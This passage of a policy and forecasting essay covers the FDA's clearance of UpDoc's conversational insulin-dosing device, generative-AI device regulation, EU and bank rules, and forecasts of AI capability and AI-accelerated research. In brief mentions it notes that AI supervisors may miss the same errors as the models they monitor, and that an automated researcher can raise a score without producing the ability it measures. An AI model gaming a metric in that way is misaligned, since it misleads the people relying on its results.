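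UpDoc differs from d-Nav mainly in that it accepts voice and chat, asks about symptoms, and can lock. It can also raise a dose every three days if the doctor allows it, whereas d-Nav raises doses no more than once a week. The FDA put both products in its category for drug-dose calculators, which falls under an old regulation for devices that calculate expected lung function.

UpDoc submitted software tests, cybersecurity tests, and studies of whether patients and clinicians could use the device safely. The company did no clinical testing for the application. The published documents do not report how many people took part in the usability studies or how often the conversation service recorded something wrong. The FDA required the software documentation it expects for products of "major" concern, because a wrong insulin dose can do serious harm.

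UpDoc's founders had already run a clinical trial of an earlier system. *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management* (Nayak, Vakili and colleagues, 2023) compared a voice app with usual care in 32 patients at Stanford over eight weeks. The 16 patients with the app reached their best insulin dose after a median of 15 days, while fewer than half of those in usual care reached theirs within the trial's 56 days. By the end, 81% of the app group had their glucose under control, compared with 25% of the usual-care group.

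The app adjusted each patient's dose an average of 7.3 times, compared with 1.6 times under usual care, so frequent adjustment probably explains much of the benefit. Mild episodes of low glucose were about equally common, with 11 in the app group and 10 in the other, and nobody had a severe one. The trial was small and did not test a language model; the app ran on Amazon's Alexa and followed fixed rules based on medical guidelines. The results support the idea of using software to adjust insulin between visits, but they don't show how accurately a language model collects the data.

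### What can UpDoc change without asking again?

The FDA also approved a predetermined change control plan for UpDoc. Such a plan lists the changes a maker intends to make later and how it will test them. The maker can then make those changes without a new submission. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* notes that the FDA published final guidance on these plans for AI devices in August 2025.

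UpDoc's plan covers five kinds of change:

- new default settings and definitions, such as the normal glucose range or the maximum dose a doctor can enter
- newly approved insulin products
- more dosing options, such as corrections before meals
- changes to the interface, including new languages
- new ways to enter the same data, such as another brand of glucose monitor

All of these changes must keep the dosing logic deterministic and the core clinical decisions unchanged. The updated software must pass every automated test. Data imported from a new source must match manually entered values exactly, and unit conversions must be error-free. Ordinary software can meet these requirements, but no developer could promise that a language model will interpret every patient correctly.

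None of the five categories covers replacing the language model. If UpDoc's supplier retired the model, the company would have to judge whether the replacement could significantly affect safety. If it could, the company would need a new clearance. UpDoc is permitted to add languages, but this can involve more than translating menus, because a model that handles English descriptions of symptoms well may do worse with Spanish ones.

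### How much of this concerns a language model?

The FDA's published documents on UpDoc mention neither a language model nor AI. In March 2026, more than two months after the clearance, *HHS starts phasing out Claude* (Aguilar, 2026), a health technology newsletter, still reported that the FDA had not yet authorized a device that relied on a language model. The public learned of the model's role from the company's launch announcement in June.

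| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2021 to December 2022 | Stanford researchers run the trial of the Alexa app |
| December 2023 | They publish the results |
| January 2024 | UpDoc launches publicly, and the trade press reports that it uses several language models |
| March to November 2025 | Patents and patent applications on its conversational system appear |
| 29 September 2025 | The FDA receives the application |
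| 23 December 2025 | The FDA clears the device and its change control plan |
| 13 January 2026 | The device appears in a public database of medical devices |
| 2 June 2026 | The American Diabetes Association announces an investment |
| 25 June 2026 | UpDoc announces the clearance and its first deployments |
| 9 September 2026 | A federal research agency chooses UpDoc to lead a project on heart failure |

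In the announcement, UpDoc (2026) described a much broader product than the one in the FDA's documents:

| | FDA's documents | Company and press |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Voice or text, with no technology named | Patient-facing language models, with GPT-4 and Google models reported in 2024 |
| Dose | Calculated from the clinician's settings by deterministic logic | Adjusted within limits approved by a physician |
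| Other tasks | Instructions to eat something sweet, check glucose or seek care | Arranging laboratory tests and coordinating with care teams |
| Clinical evidence | No clinical testing for this application | A "landmark" trial at Stanford |

Innolitics was unsure in June whether the company was announcing the December clearance or a newer one. The law firms McGuireWoods, in *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens*, and Steptoe both treat the announced device as the one cleared in December. Steptoe says the dosing logic is locked down and the language model handles the conversation.

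The FDA may have seen much more about the model in the company's confidential application. Judging by the public evidence, the agency accepted a conversational way of entering data into a dose calculator. This is a useful precedent for other compound systems, but it is weak evidence that the FDA would trust a language model with a clinical decision.

### A possible framework for generative AI

On 18 August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on how it should regulate medical devices that use generative AI. Its discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, is not draft guidance and does not commit the agency to anything.

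The FDA usually tests software on a representative sample of inputs. According to *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026), the agency has said that generative AI may have too many possible inputs and outputs for this to be practical. Unlike a dose calculator, which takes a few numbers, a chatbot can receive anything a patient says.

The FDA would start by placing each function on a grid. One axis measures how independently the software acts. Its levels, from least to most independent, are giving information, directing someone to act, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting alone. The other axis measures how much harm a wrong output could cause if someone relied on it. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes some of the agency's examples. Advice to use hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low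 risk, while advice on adjusting long-acting insulin is high risk even if the software only gives information. Prescribing an antibiotic for confirmed strep throat without supervision is less risky than ordering a clot-dissolving drug for a stroke.

The FDA would then assess a device's competence, partly in the way medical boards assess doctors. It proposes tests of safety, clinical skill and performance across different patients and conditions, with extra tests for agents. These would check, among other things, whether the device recognises emergencies without sending every patient to hospital, stays within its intended use during a long conversation, calculates doses correctly, and answers consistently when a question is rephrased.

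The developer would also have to confirm that the device works in realistic use. The options range from running it on old patient data to a prospective trial, and include shadow deployment, in which the device processes live cases but doctors don't see its output. The FDA is also considering whether to compare a device with a typical clinician or with the care the patient would otherwise receive. The choice could matter a great deal where patients would otherwise wait several months for care.

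The most important proposal for compound systems is that the FDA would test the finished device as patients or doctors use it. Good results for the underlying model wouldn't be enough, because prompts, retrieval, guardrails and the interface also affect performance, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini points out. A proof that the dose calculator is correct wouldn't be enough either, if the conversation service might give it the wrong symptoms.

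#### Monitoring and model updates

Some failures are too rare to find before release. If a device gives a dangerous answer once in 1,000 conversations, reviewers who read 500 conversations have a 61% chance of seeing no dangerous answer. They would need to read about 3,000 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The FDA therefore asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Developers might repeat the tests on a schedule, have independent clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watch for declining performance.

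The FDA also asks whether AI supervisors could do some of the monitoring, and how to evaluate them. Like other AI checkers, these supervisors might miss the same errors as the model they supervise. Innolitics strongly favours more monitoring in exchange for lighter studies before release, since early trials can bankrupt a small company. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, is more doubtful. The FDA has offered a similar trade for other devices, but in Lenz's experience it has been reluctant to make it.

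Updates are a particular problem when a device uses another company's model. OpenAI or Google could change a model that a medical app depends on, and the app's maker might not know until patients got different answers. The FDA asks how contracts and technical controls could prevent this. For example, the maker might use a fixed version and repeat its tests before accepting a new one.

The FDA also suggests that model developers could voluntarily give it confidential information in a master file, which device makers could then cite. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that a master file would not mean the model was approved for medical use, because each device maker would still have to evaluate its own product. Model developers may see little reason to share the information unless their customers demand it.

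### After the comment period

The FDA's comment period closed on 19 October 2026. RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, reports in *GenAI* that the agency received more than 500 comments with conflicting advice. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supported judging risk by independence and consequences, but warned that badly calibrated rules could delay useful products (*Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework*, 2026). Groups of healthcare providers want developers to be responsible for safety and performance, arguing that a device's maker can evaluate it better than a doctor can (Vaidya, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, 2026).

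*How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the FDA still planned to develop a policy in early November. Covington's lawyers think formal policy could take months or years. The agency published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, an action plan in 2021, and its main guidance years later. But it accepted the first change control plans in 2020, before Congress had explicitly authorised them. Individual clearances such as UpDoc's may again set the practical rules before the guidance does.

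### Cases where the model does more

The FDA's TEMPO pilot, announced in December 2025, covers digital devices for several chronic conditions, including mental illness. Companies in the pilot may offer a device before the FDA has authorised it, while they collect data on how patients do. Yesil Science's *FDA bypasses authorization for generative AI devices* (2026) describes this as letting medical AI reach patients before its safety is proven.

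One participant is Limbic, a British company with an AI therapy device. A developer can't split therapy into a conversation and a calculation, as UpDoc did with insulin, because the conversation is the treatment. If Limbic's device does well, the pilot will provide evidence about a language model in a central clinical role. For now, Limbic's participation shows only that the FDA is willing to collect that evidence from real patients.

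The startup RecovryAI has a chatbot for people recovering from joint replacements. Aguilar reports that the FDA gave the chatbot breakthrough status, which brings closer contact with the agency during development and faster review but doesn't allow the company to sell the device.

States have run their own experiments, because they decide who may practise medicine. In January 2026 Utah announced that it would let software from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs without a doctor approving each renewal. The programme excludes controlled substances. The patient already has a prescription from a human clinician, so the software mainly has to assess whether continuing is safe. Utah later approved a similar pilot by Legion Health for some psychiatric drugs. The Star's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that many doctors are wary of the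 Utah programme.

Doctors review Doctronic's first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the software renews those prescriptions on its own. If they found no serious errors in 250 independent cases, the true error rate could still be as high as 1.2%, at the usual 95% confidence level. This review would catch a frequent problem but could easily miss a dangerous interaction that affects one patient in a thousand.

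General health chatbots have the widest role and often the least oversight. OpenAI launched a health feature for ChatGPT in January 2026 and said it was not intended for diagnosis or treatment. The FDA regulates devices according to their intended medical purpose, so a general chatbot can discuss insulin with millions of people without the review that UpDoc needed. In the discussion paper, the agency did not settle which chatbot functions count as devices, but it suggested that directive advice is no less directive when the chatbot also tells users to consult a doctor. If that became policy, such disclaimers could be less useful to developers.

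### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act regulates models and systems separately. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to document them and give information to companies that build on them. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks. The rules for "high-risk" uses apply to whole AI systems, so a company that builds a medical device on someone else's model is responsible for the device.

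The high-risk rules do not apply yet. EU lawmakers postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late:

| Type of system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring and judging a person's creditworthiness | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| AI in products that already need outside safety approval, such as many medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 |

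Providers of these systems will have to manage risks, keep logs, allow human oversight, and show that the systems are suitably accurate and robust. Existing medical-device law continues to apply in the meantime. Cars and aircraft mostly stay under their own safety laws, which the EU can update to reflect the Act's requirements.

The Act also has something close to a change control plan. A substantial change to a high-risk system requires a new assessment, but for systems that keep learning, changes that the provider specified and had assessed at the start do not count as substantial. The Act also at least partly addresses the FDA's concern about third-party models, because a supplier of a component used in a high-risk system must generally agree in writing to give the system's provider the information and technical access it needs.

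### US bank rules on model risk

American banks have long had to manage what regulators call model risk, the risk of losses from a model that is wrong or misused. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other federal regulators replaced their 2011 guidance. The new guidance covers quantitative methods that use statistical, economic or financial theory to produce estimates, such as the probability that a borrower will default. Under this guidance, which is not legally binding, banks should test these models before use, have sufficiently independent people challenge them, and monitor the results.

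This guidance would not easily fit either half of a system like UpDoc. Its definition of a model excludes simple arithmetic and deterministic rules. It also excludes generative AI and agents from its scope because the regulators consider them too new and fast-changing. If a bank used a language model to read loan applications, a statistical model to estimate the risk of default, and a fixed rule to set the maximum loan, the guidance would directly cover only the statistical model. The bank would still have to control the other parts under its general duties.

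Other laws may affect the design more. An American lender that refuses someone credit must give the specific reasons. A language model can easily write a plausible explanation that had nothing to do with the decision. A separate scoring model with a few known inputs makes it easier to work out which of them lowered the score, although a complex scoring model can be hard to explain too.

### Do the rules favour modular designs or narrow uses?

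UpDoc has both a modular design and a narrow use, so we can't tell from its clearance alone which mattered more. Changing one while keeping the other the same would make this easier to tell.

If an app did the same job as UpDoc but let the language model choose the dose, the company would find it much harder to argue that the app was equivalent to d-Nav, and would probably need to provide clinical evidence. Innolitics advises developers who want to avoid the De Novo process to put deterministic clinical logic behind a conversational interface. The 510(k) process therefore favours modular designs where an older device already does the critical calculation. The FDA has cleared other narrow dosing products through this process, including an app that adjusts insulin from continuous glucose readings (Pennic, 2026, *FDA Clears DreaMed MODI*). But the process gives no similar advantage to a therapy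 chatbot, which has no established calculator to build around.

The two insulin apps could occupy the same place on the grid in the FDA's discussion paper, because they direct the same action and an error in either could do the same harm. The modular app would be easier to test, since its dosing software accepts only a limited range of inputs, but its maker would still have to test the conversation. If the FDA adopts this approach, modular design will make it easier for a company to produce evidence but won't reduce the amount required for a given use.

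The EU's risk categories also depend mainly on a system's purpose, but they favour narrow uses more directly. A system with a listed high-risk use can be exempt from the strict rules if it only does a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a human decision, and doesn't profile people. A single model that sorts documents could therefore qualify, while a system that judges a person's creditworthiness would not, even if it were carefully divided and had good deterministic components.

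The bank guidance does not clearly favour either deterministic components or narrow uses. A bank can avoid some validation work by using fixed rules, but those rules have to be good enough for the decision. The guidance does not cover generative AI, which gives banks more freedom but less certainty about what an examiner will accept. Utah's programme is better evidence that a narrow use can be enough, since the state limited the drugs and the type of decision but did not require a deterministic component to make the decision.

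UpDoc's next project may help distinguish between the two explanations. In September 2026, ARPA-H, a US government agency that funds health research, selected the company to develop an autonomous agent for heart failure that the FDA could authorise. The award is worth up to $9.2 million, and Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA are also involved (Pennic, 2026, *ARPA-H Awards UpDoc Up to $9.2M to Lead ADVOCATE Autonomous Clinical AI*). Heart failure patients often take several drugs that affect blood pressure and the kidneys, so the agent will need to weigh more than a few glucose readings. If fixed rules can still make the main decisions, the design that worked for insulin will also work for a broader task. If they can't, the FDA will have to decide how much of the treatment to leave to the model.

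## How should the expected design change forecasts of capability?

Expecting language models to be only one part of future systems could lengthen or shorten a forecast, depending on what the other parts are and whether the forecast already includes their effect. Highly capable AI may be further away than it looks if some of those parts don't exist yet, or closer if engineers can add parts to today's models without waiting for better models.

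### Why the same belief can point either way

The case for longer forecasts starts from lists of missing abilities, such as Hassabis's, which includes continual learning, better memory and long-term planning. If a capability needs $k$ separate inventions, and each independently has probability $p$ of arriving by a certain date, the chance of having them all by then is $p^k$. For four inventions with a 60% chance each, that is about 13%.

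This calculation can easily make a forecast timeline too long. The same laboratories and the same growth in computing power would produce all four inventions, so they are likely to arrive early together or late together. If they always arrived together, the chance of getting all four would be 60%. Some may also turn out to be unnecessary. Hassabis listed several gaps but expected only one or two big breakthroughs. At 60% each, the chance would be 60% for one or 36% for two.

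Herd drew the opposite conclusion in 2023, because memory and executive function looked easy to add to existing models. In *Capabilities and alignment of LLM cognitive architectures*, he predicted that such additions would make AI that threatens humanity arrive sooner, though they would probably not be enough to produce it. This argument works for parts that engineers already know how to build, but it gives no reason to expect a quick solution to continual learning.

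### Measuring added parts in training compute

In December 2023, Tom Davidson and colleagues proposed a common unit for such additions in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. Their unit is the compute-equivalent gain, which is how much more training compute a model would need to improve as much as it does with the addition. If $f(C)$ is the score of a model trained with compute $C$, and $f^{+}(C)$ is its score with the addition, the gain $g$ satisfies

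$$f(gC) = f^{+}(C).$$

Suppose ten times as much training compute raises a test score by 20 points, and a search tool raises it by 14. If the score rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, adding the tool raises the score as much as multiplying training compute by $10^{14/20}$, or about five.

Davidson and colleagues reviewed published results for tools, prompting, scaffolding, choosing among several answers, and generating better training data. Most of the techniques improved a benchmark score more than using five times as much training compute would have, and some improved it more than using twenty times as much would have. Techniques that required fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

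To use such a gain in a forecast, we have to convert it into time. If effective compute, meaning training compute adjusted for better algorithms, grows by a factor of $G$ each year, a $g$-fold gain equals $\log g / \log G$ years of progress. With tenfold annual growth, a fivefold gain equals about eight months of progress and a twentyfold gain about 16.

These figures describe 2023 models and apply only to the tasks on which researchers measured them. For example, access to a calculator is equivalent to a lot of extra training compute on arithmetic, but to none on essays. The gains from two techniques may not multiply, because both may fix the same mistakes. Compute-equivalent gain also stops being a useful measure when no amount of training would help. A model whose training ended last month cannot have learned yesterday's news from it, so the compute-equivalent gain from search would be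 infinite.

### How fast the time horizon is growing

METR's time horizon, the length of task an agent completes half the time, is a better starting point for current forecasts because METR measures it in hours of human work. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the horizon doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023, and every 89 days since 2024. METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026 and found some capabilities still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

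If the horizon is $h_0$ now and doubles every $D$ days, then after $t$ days it will be

$$h(t) = h_0 \cdot 2^{t/D}.$$

Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Extending each of METR's three trends from there to the start of 2028 gives very different results:

| Doubling time | Horizon at the start of 2028 | In 40-hour weeks |
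|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 140 hours | 3.5 |
| 131 days | 470 hours | 12 |
| 89 days | 2,700 hours | 67 |

The choice of trend line changes the forecast by a factor of 19. The starting point is also uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the task suite it was using in May 2026. That suite had 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest.

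The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than their lengths. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by no more than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR's more skilled testers did the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

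Recent forecasts based on the long-run trend have been too cautious. In January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, Cotra predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. Within two months, Opus 4.6 made that forecast look much too conservative. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, when reinforcement learning makes up a sizable share of spending on compute. Developers could raise that spending very quickly while it was a small part of the total, but they can't keep up that pace indefinitely.

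A long horizon on METR's tasks may also be a poor guide to performance on ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally with METR-style horizons estimated from a general capability index. For the same models at 80% success, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Critics have objected that the index may be a poor measure and that some of the internal tasks may have been impossible, but the gap is too large to ignore. METR's tasks are self-contained, while an employee's task often depends on months of earlier conversations and decisions. Better memory might therefore help more at work than METR's tasks would suggest.

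### Counting the same gain twice

METR always tests a model inside a harness, such as ReAct or Codex. It tries a new model on a small set of practice tasks, chooses a harness, fixes any obvious problems, and then runs the model on the main tasks. The time-horizon trend therefore already includes whatever models have gained from better harnesses. A forecaster who extends the trend and then adds further gains for future harness improvements counts part of that progress twice.

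With a doubling time of 131 days, the horizon grows 6.9-fold a year. Suppose better harnesses supply a factor of 1.3 each year and better models supply the remaining factor of 5.3. Someone who multiplies 6.9 by another 1.3 counts the harness gains twice, and will overestimate the horizon by 30% after one year and by a factor of 2.2 after three. That mistake would bring the forecast forward by about five months.

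Pessimists can make a similar mistake by moving a forecast later because models lack continual learning. Time horizons grew from minutes to hours without it, so the trend already reflects its absence. A later forecast makes sense only if the gap will matter more as tasks get longer. It might, since an agent can keep its notes on a 12-hour task in the context window but would need to learn a great deal during a year-long project. A forecaster who expects this should say roughly at what task length the trend will slow.

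An upward adjustment can also be reasonable if the new component is of a kind that past systems did not have, or if developers start improving harnesses faster than before. A world model for robots would be a new kind of component, although METR's software tasks would not measure its effect.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a hint that tools have contributed to the recent speed-up. Progress had accelerated on three measures of capability, concentrated in programming and mathematics, but not on a machine-learning test in which models have no external tools. The group suggests that developers haven't focused on this kind of task in recent reinforcement learning. It also had only about a year of earlier data for the test, so it could have missed a change.

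METR's own data give a rough idea of how much progress a better harness is worth. In January 2026, METR moved its tests from one software platform to another, which also changed the harness slightly. It compared five models on both, using the same tasks. The time equivalent of a difference between horizons $h_a$ and $h_b$ is

$$D \log_2 (h_a / h_b).$$

If the horizon doubles every 131 days ($D$), the longer horizons on the old platform were equivalent to 81 days of progress for GPT-4o and 35 for o3. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a longer horizon on the new platform, equivalent to 56 days. On a larger set of tasks, each of the three models that METR tested on both platforms had nearly the same horizon on both. This fits METR's earlier comparison of commercial and general harnesses, which found no clear difference. Even a harness that doubled the horizon would be equivalent to only about four months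 of progress.

These estimates are smaller than most of those in Davidson and colleagues' survey, partly because they compare one working harness with another, while the survey often compared a model that had a technique with one that had nothing in its place. A forecaster should use the smaller figures for a better version of a familiar harness, and consider larger ones only for a component that does something new.

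### A forecast with three possible designs

A forecaster who is unsure about the design can make a separate forecast for each possible design and combine them. *On the future of language models* describes three routes to much more capable AI: further training of language models, better scaffolding around them, and replacement by another form of AI. It describes the timing of all three as unclear. The example below uses similar categories and invented numbers to forecast whether, by the end of 2028, a system will be able to complete half of the month-long projects in most office jobs without help.

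| Design | Probability of the design | Chance of the capability | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absorption: a single model does nearly all the thinking | 50% | 60% | 30 points |
| Known parts: the system also needs solvers, checkers or world models that engineers can build with existing methods | 35% | 50% | 17.5 points |
| Missing part: the system needs something nobody has invented | 15% | 15% | 2.3 points |

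In general,

$$P(\text{capability}) = \sum_i P(\text{design}_i)\, P(\text{capability} \mid \text{design}_i),$$

which here comes to about 50%. Moving a share $w$ of the probability from design $i$ to design $j$ changes the total by $w$ times the difference between their chances in the third column.

| Absorption | Known parts | Missing part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 20% | 5% | 56% |
| 50% | 35% | 15% | 50% |
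| 30% | 55% | 15% | 48% |
| 30% | 35% | 35% | 41% |
| 15% | 35% | 50% | 34% |

Moving 20 points of probability from absorption to known parts lowers the total by only two points. If Herd is right that cheap parts speed up progress, the chance under known parts might be 70% instead of 50%, and the move would raise the total by two points instead. Moving the same 20 points from absorption to a missing part lowers the total by nine. For a capability forecast, then, whether future systems will be compound or single matters much less than whether they need something nobody knows how to build.

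The chances in the third column depend on how fast research goes, and AI may be about to make it much faster. We can split each one according to whether AI greatly speeds up AI research before 2029:

| Design | Chance with a large speed-up | Chance without one |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption | 90% | 50% |
| Known parts | 80% | 40% |
| Missing part | 45% | 5% |

With a 25% probability of a large speed-up, these figures reproduce the 60%, 50% and 15% used above. Raising that probability from 20% to 60% would raise the total from 48% to 64%, a difference of 16 points with no change in the expected design.

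The two questions are connected, though. If the missing part is something like the ability to learn from experience, AI may not be able to do research well without it. If a speed-up has only a 5% chance in that case, the chance of the capability under the missing-part design drops from 15% to 7%. The overall probability barely changes for someone who gives that design a probability of 15%, but it falls from 34% to 30% for someone who gives it 50%.

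### What the forecasters disagree about

Forecasts changed a lot in 2026. In January, Hassabis told Kantrowitz that AGI was five to ten years away. By October, he expected it in two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026).

In November, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published its latest forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The group expects a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027. At roughly that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. The forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much.

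The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had expected superintelligence to take at least most of a decade, but changed his mind over the three months to mid-November. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) estimates that AI matching the best human AI researchers is at most a couple of years away. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects it to take longer. Erdil debated Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026).

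| Forecaster | Date of forecast | What the forecast covers | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | January 2026 | AGI with all human cognitive abilities | Five to ten years |
| Hassabis | October 2026 | AGI | Two to three years |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
| Patel | November 2026 | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
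| Erdil | November 2026 | An intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

The milestones differ, so the dates are not directly comparable. Hassabis's definition of AGI, for example, includes the creativity of Einstein and the physical skill of an athlete, while a Superhuman AI Researcher would not need physical skill.

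Erdil says he and Kokotajlo differ mainly in how much each believes in a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems speed up AI progress enormously even with a fixed supply of computer chips. Architecture explains little of their disagreement. Erdil gives this scenario a 10% to 20% chance over the next three years, and Kokotajlo more than 50%. Kokotajlo accepts that current systems have serious limitations, such as needing far more data than people do, but thinks these will "melt away relatively quickly" once AI automates the research.

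Someone can believe that today's models lack important abilities and still expect those abilities soon. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel says that today's models are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities. He notes that GPT-6 can solve famous mathematical problems but can't do his video editor's job. He nevertheless expects automated research to make as much progress in one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6, and to fix these weaknesses along the way.

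The AI Futures Project's earlier revisions also had little to do with design. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) attributed the move in Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding, from late 2029 to mid-2028, to three changes. METR's time-horizon trend had become steeper, new models had stayed on it, and Kokotajlo had cut the 80%-success horizon he thought necessary from three years to one. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) said in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows what horizon would be long enough for automated coding, or whether any finite horizon would be. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers.

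Hassabis's change is harder to explain. He may have decided that the missing breakthroughs were closer, that fewer were needed, or that AI would help to find them. His January list of gaps clearly did not determine his date, which moved several years earlier in nine months. Forecasters should take that change into account before using the list to lengthen their own estimates.

### Could AI invent the missing parts?

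The main evidence for a research speed-up comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found capabilities advancing roughly twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's contribution to research probably accounts for most of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI's contribution alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast.

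Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up by November was below 4% in even the AI Futures Project's most aggressive model. The estimate is also hard to check, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR says its own researchers and Anthropic's are still very uncertain about how to interpret it. Forecasters have good reason to move only part of the way towards a surprising estimate when it rests on evidence that outsiders can't see.

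AI could double a laboratory's pace of research by running more experiments and writing code faster, while people still supply the important ideas. Faster research therefore doesn't necessarily lead to new kinds of components.

METR's November tests suggest that models are still weaker at work that requires judgment than at coding. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues tested public models on abilities that matter for AI research (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

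Patel thinks AI research needs less of this kind of judgment than it seems to. AI has solved some of the hardest problems in mathematics without showing that it can ask deep questions or open new fields. Mathematicians care about new concepts for their own sake, but an AI company mostly wants to know whether a change makes a model better, and it can often find out by running an experiment. His example is the transformer. Many researchers had seen the value of attention, its central mechanism, before the 2017 paper. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas has told him that someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier. A system that kept combining known ideas might have done so.

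One critic, Cindy Wu, answered that choosing what to measure is most of the work. An automated researcher can improve a score without producing the ability the score was meant to measure. Patel replied that good measures already exist, such as how quickly a model masters a video game it has never seen. That would be a fair test of learning from experience. But METR's result on designing evaluations supports Wu's point that models are still poor at designing such measures themselves.

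Patel also worked with Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, to compare training data and model architectures from 2019 to 2026. They found that better data contributed more than better architectures to progress in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Most of the improvement in data came from better filtering and from synthetic text, which machine-learning researchers can work on without expertise in other fields. If that continues, AI could speed up progress a great deal without inventing a new architecture. The result doesn't show that better data would be enough for continual learning, since none of the systems they compared had solved it.

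On this evidence, the 45% chance given earlier to the missing-part design with a large speed-up may be too high. If it is 20% instead, and the probability of a speed-up is 60%, a forecaster who thinks a missing part is 15% likely would lower the total by about two points, and one who thinks it is 50% likely would lower it by 7.5 points.

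## How should it change forecasts of reliable use in regulated settings?

A capability forecast predicts when an AI system will first be able to do a task. Regulated use comes later, because a company still has to turn the capability into a product, show that it works reliably, and persuade regulators and customers to accept the evidence. Stanford's trial of insulin adjustment by voice ended in December 2022, but UpDoc did not announce its first deployments until June 2026. The FDA's review took less than three of those 42 months.

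### Five stages of delay

Building covers the product, including its safety controls, logs and connections to other software. In validation, the developer gathers evidence that the product works for the people who will use it. Review is the time a regulator takes to judge that evidence. Integration is the customer's work, such as linking the product to medical records and training staff. Settling liability, or who pays when something goes wrong, takes no fixed amount of time, but a hospital's lawyers or insurers can stop a project over it at any time.

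The table compares two designs for a device that adjusts a drug dose. The numbers of months are invented.

| Stage | Language model chooses the dose | Fixed software chooses the dose | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building | 6 | 8 | The modular design has more parts to connect |
| Validation | 18 | 8 | Engineers can test the dosing software exhaustively |
| Review | 10 | 3 | An older dose calculator can serve as the predicate |
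| Integration | 9 | 9 | Hospitals have the same work to do |
| Total | 43 | 28 | |

A modular design mainly shortens validation and review, and it does so only where a fixed rule can make the critical decision. It may also help with liability, since separate logs make it easier to identify which part failed, but it can involve more companies that might blame one another. Making developers responsible, as the provider groups in Vaidya's report want, would only partly settle who pays.

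Faster AI research shortens some of these stages more than others. AI can already write much of the software, but a trial that follows patients for a year takes at least a year. If general capabilities arrive a year earlier than expected, regulated use may therefore begin less than a year earlier.

### Have agents become more reliable?

Average scores leave out much of what a regulator needs to know. For example, New York City's chatbot for businesses gave different wrong answers to ten journalists who asked it the same question. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measured such behaviour separately from accuracy.

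For consistency, they ran each task five times. If $\hat{p}_t$ is the share of runs that succeeded on task $t$, outcome consistency over $T$ tasks is

$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} (2\hat{p}_t - 1)^2.$$

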